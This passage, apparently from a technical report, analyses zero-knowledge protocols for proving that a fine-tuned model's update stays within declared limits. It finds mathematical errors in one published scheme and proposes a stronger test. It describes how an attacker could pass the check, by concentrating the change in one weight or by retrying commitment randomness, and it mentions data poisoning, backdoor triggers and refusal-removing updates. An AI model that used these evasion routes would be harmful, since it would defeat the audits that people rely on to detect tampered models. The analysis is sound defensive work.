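The protocol should therefore reject about 63 of 500 such updates, not 498. To reject 498, it would need a threshold of about $2.3\varepsilon$, which would also reject about 60% of honest updates whose norm was exactly at the limit. The experiment may have used a different threshold from the one in the text.

Concentrated updates are even harder to catch. If only one weight changes, every projection is exactly as large as that change, whatever the signs. An attacker could therefore change a single weight by 4.4 times the limit and pass the check every time.

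The proof of the theorem contains the likely source of the error. A standard lemma gives an upper bound on the probability that a projection is large:

$$\Pr\big[|z_i| > \tau\big] \le 2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\|\Delta W\|_F^2}\right) .$$

The lemma gives an upper bound on a probability, which is enough to show that honest updates pass. Showing that oversized updates fail requires a lower bound on the same probability. The lemma does not provide one, but the proof sketch uses it as if it did.

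The appendix doesn't solve the problem, because it applies the formula to the probability that a projection is small. For an update of norm $1.5\varepsilon$, this gives a probability of at most 2.7% that a projection stays within the threshold, whereas the normal approximation gives 99.7%. For an update close to zero, projections are certain to stay within the threshold, but the appendix's formula would put that probability near zero. No later version of the paper appears to correct this mistake.

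The formula for the number of projections has a separate flaw. It is

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{4 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil ,$$

so with $\delta = 0.005$, the limit of 3.0 used for GPT-2 would require three projections, and a limit of 0.1 would require 2,120. Yet expressing all the weights in different units changes $\varepsilon$ without making the test any easier or harder.

### A better test of the norm

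The square of a projection equals the squared norm on average, so the verifier could limit the sum of the squares instead of limiting each projection separately. The fine-tuner would commit to the squares and prove in zero knowledge that they add up to no more than a threshold.

With 40 projections, a threshold of $66.8\varepsilon^2$ would wrongly reject 0.5% of updates whose norm equals the limit. The table compares this test with the published one, using the normal approximation for both.

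| Norm of the update | Rejected by the published test | Rejected by the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| $1.5\varepsilon$ | 13% | 88% |
| $2\varepsilon$ | 68% | Over 99.9% |
| $3\varepsilon$ | 99.8% | Practically 100% |

The higher rate of false rejections explains only part of the improvement. Lowering the published threshold until it also rejected 0.5% of updates at the limit would raise the 13% to about 35%. The sum of squares would also catch the attacker who changes a single weight by $1.5\varepsilon$, because every squared projection would be $2.25\varepsilon^2$ and the sum would be $90\varepsilon^2$, well above the threshold.

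A test based on the sum of squares would need about 85 projections to reject 99.6% of updates of norm $1.5\varepsilon$. The published test would need roughly 50,000, because its threshold rises with the number of projections.

Even a 99.6% rejection rate may be too low if the signs come from a hash function. A dishonest fine-tuner could change the signs by changing the random numbers in the commitment, and repeat this in private until an oversized update passes. At a pass rate of 0.4%, this would take about 250 attempts on average. Reducing the pass rate to $2^{-128}$, a common standard in cryptography, would take roughly 900 projections for an update of norm $1.5\varepsilon$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that means about 15 billion random signs. In the published protocol, the verifier regenerates the signs, which conflicts with the claim that verification time doesn't depend on the size of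 the matrix.

### The lower bound for unstructured changes

Shang and colleagues argue that their proofs can be short only because the limits impose some structure on the update. Their theorem covers updates that may change any of a model's $n$ weights, up to a fixed share of them. For such updates, the length of a proof that holds against a cheater with unlimited computing power must grow roughly in proportion to $n$.

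The argument uses a communication problem. Alice and Bob each have a list of $n$ bits, and the lists differ either in at most $t$ places or in at least $3t$. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then decide which. If short proofs existed, Alice could send one as her message. Shang and colleagues cite a result that any reliable message must have length of order $n$, which would rule out short proofs.

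This argument has two gaps, again according to this report's own check. First, Alice would need both models to compute the proof, but she has only one of the lists. Second, the communication problem is much easier than the theorem requires. Suppose the lists have a million bits and differ in either at most 10% or at least 30% of places. Alice can send Bob her bits at 100 random positions. Bob should find about 10 or fewer differences in the first case and about 30 or more in the second, so if he draws the line at 20, he will be wrong at most about 1% of the time. Sending the positions and bits takes about 2,100 bits instead of a million. The known bounds of order $n$ apply to much finer distinctions, where the two distances differ by only about $\sqrt n$.

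Even a correct version of the theorem would not cover most proofs used in practice. Liao and colleagues distinguish proofs, which hold against unlimited computing power, from arguments, which hold only if the cheater cannot solve certain hard problems. The binding commitment described earlier relies on such a problem, since anyone who could reverse exponentiation could open it to a different weight. General-purpose systems can produce short arguments for any condition that a computer can check efficiently, including a limit of 10% on changed weights. Shang and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't rule these out. Structure can still greatly reduce the computation needed to produce an argument, which may matter more to a fine-tuner than the argument's length.

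### What a valid proof is worth

Requiring a sound proof would let the hospital in the earlier example detect a false declaration, such as a rank-40 update declared as rank 8, without seeing the weights. The supplier could keep a valuable model private, and the hospital would not have to trust the supplier's description of it.

The proof does not protect against harmful updates that stay within the limits. Under a rank-8 limit, a perfect proof system would correctly certify the rank-6 changes that made a Llama 2 model comply with most harmful requests.

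The proof also applies only to the weights inside the commitment. A dishonest company could certify one model and serve another. Separate zero-knowledge proofs can show that a committed model produced a particular answer, but the company would need one for every answer a customer wanted to check. The proof also limits only the change from the base model it uses. If a company fine-tunes a model ten times and proves each time that the norm of the latest update is at most 1, the total update could have a norm of 10. A verifier who wants to limit the total has to insist that the proof measure the update against the original base model's commitment.

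A verifier who can see both sets of weights needs none of this cryptography, and can subtract them, measure the update exactly and run the detectors that compare directions. When the weights are private, a similar proof could cover at least one of those detectors. The norm protocol already proves inner products between the hidden update and public lists of random signs. Replacing the signs with the reference updates from TRACE would let a fine-tuner prove how closely an update resembles harmful training. An attacker who knew the references could try to train an update that doesn't resemble them, so this would work best if the verifier revealed them only after the fine-tuner had committed to the weights.

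### Proving the training or the behaviour

Other researchers try to prove how a fine-tuner produced the update. Liao and colleagues prove each calculation in LoRA training separately, from the model's prediction to the change in $A$ and $B$. The rank limit then holds automatically, and a fine-tuner cannot edit the weights by hand between steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs that a released model came from a public starting point, a declared training programme and a committed dataset. The commitments also cover the data's sources and licences.

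In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how the finished model performs without proving how it was trained. The fine-tuner commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the fine-tuner can't tailor the model to them. The fine-tuner then proves the model's score on those texts, which could measure how well it predicts text or how likely it is to refuse harmful requests.

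| Work | What the proof establishes | Largest model tested | Time to produce | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | The update is within declared limits | GPT-2 | 6.2 minutes | 10.5 milliseconds |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA training step on one example was correct | 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | Under 4 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The model has a stated score on the auditor's texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Under half a second |

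The times are not directly comparable. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of the model separately, so 131 seconds is not the time for a complete proof. They also used a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers, which may behave slightly differently from the original. Liao and colleagues' times exclude the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds.

Proving a whole training run is still very slow. Liao and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of about 1,000, although their times for a 3-billion-parameter model, 122 seconds with a proof and 0.89 seconds without, differ by a factor of about 137. At 122 seconds per example, proving 1,000 steps would take about 34 hours with one example per step, or about 45 days on one processor with 32 examples per step if the time grew in proportion. Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes per training step for Kaizen, an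 earlier system, on a small image classifier.

A proof of training is also valid when a fine-tuner commits to a poisoned dataset and trains on it correctly, so its usefulness depends on what someone knows about the data. Because the fine-tuner is committed to that dataset, a regulator could later demand to inspect it. Inspection would help against crude poison, such as an odd phrase repeated in 181 film reviews, but probably not against the lists of numbers that made GPT-2 sycophantic.

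A proof of behaviour could catch either attack if the auditor's test texts brought out the bad behaviour. For example, it could show that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests, even if the update was small and low in rank. To catch a backdoor, the auditor would have to include the trigger in the test texts without knowing what it was.
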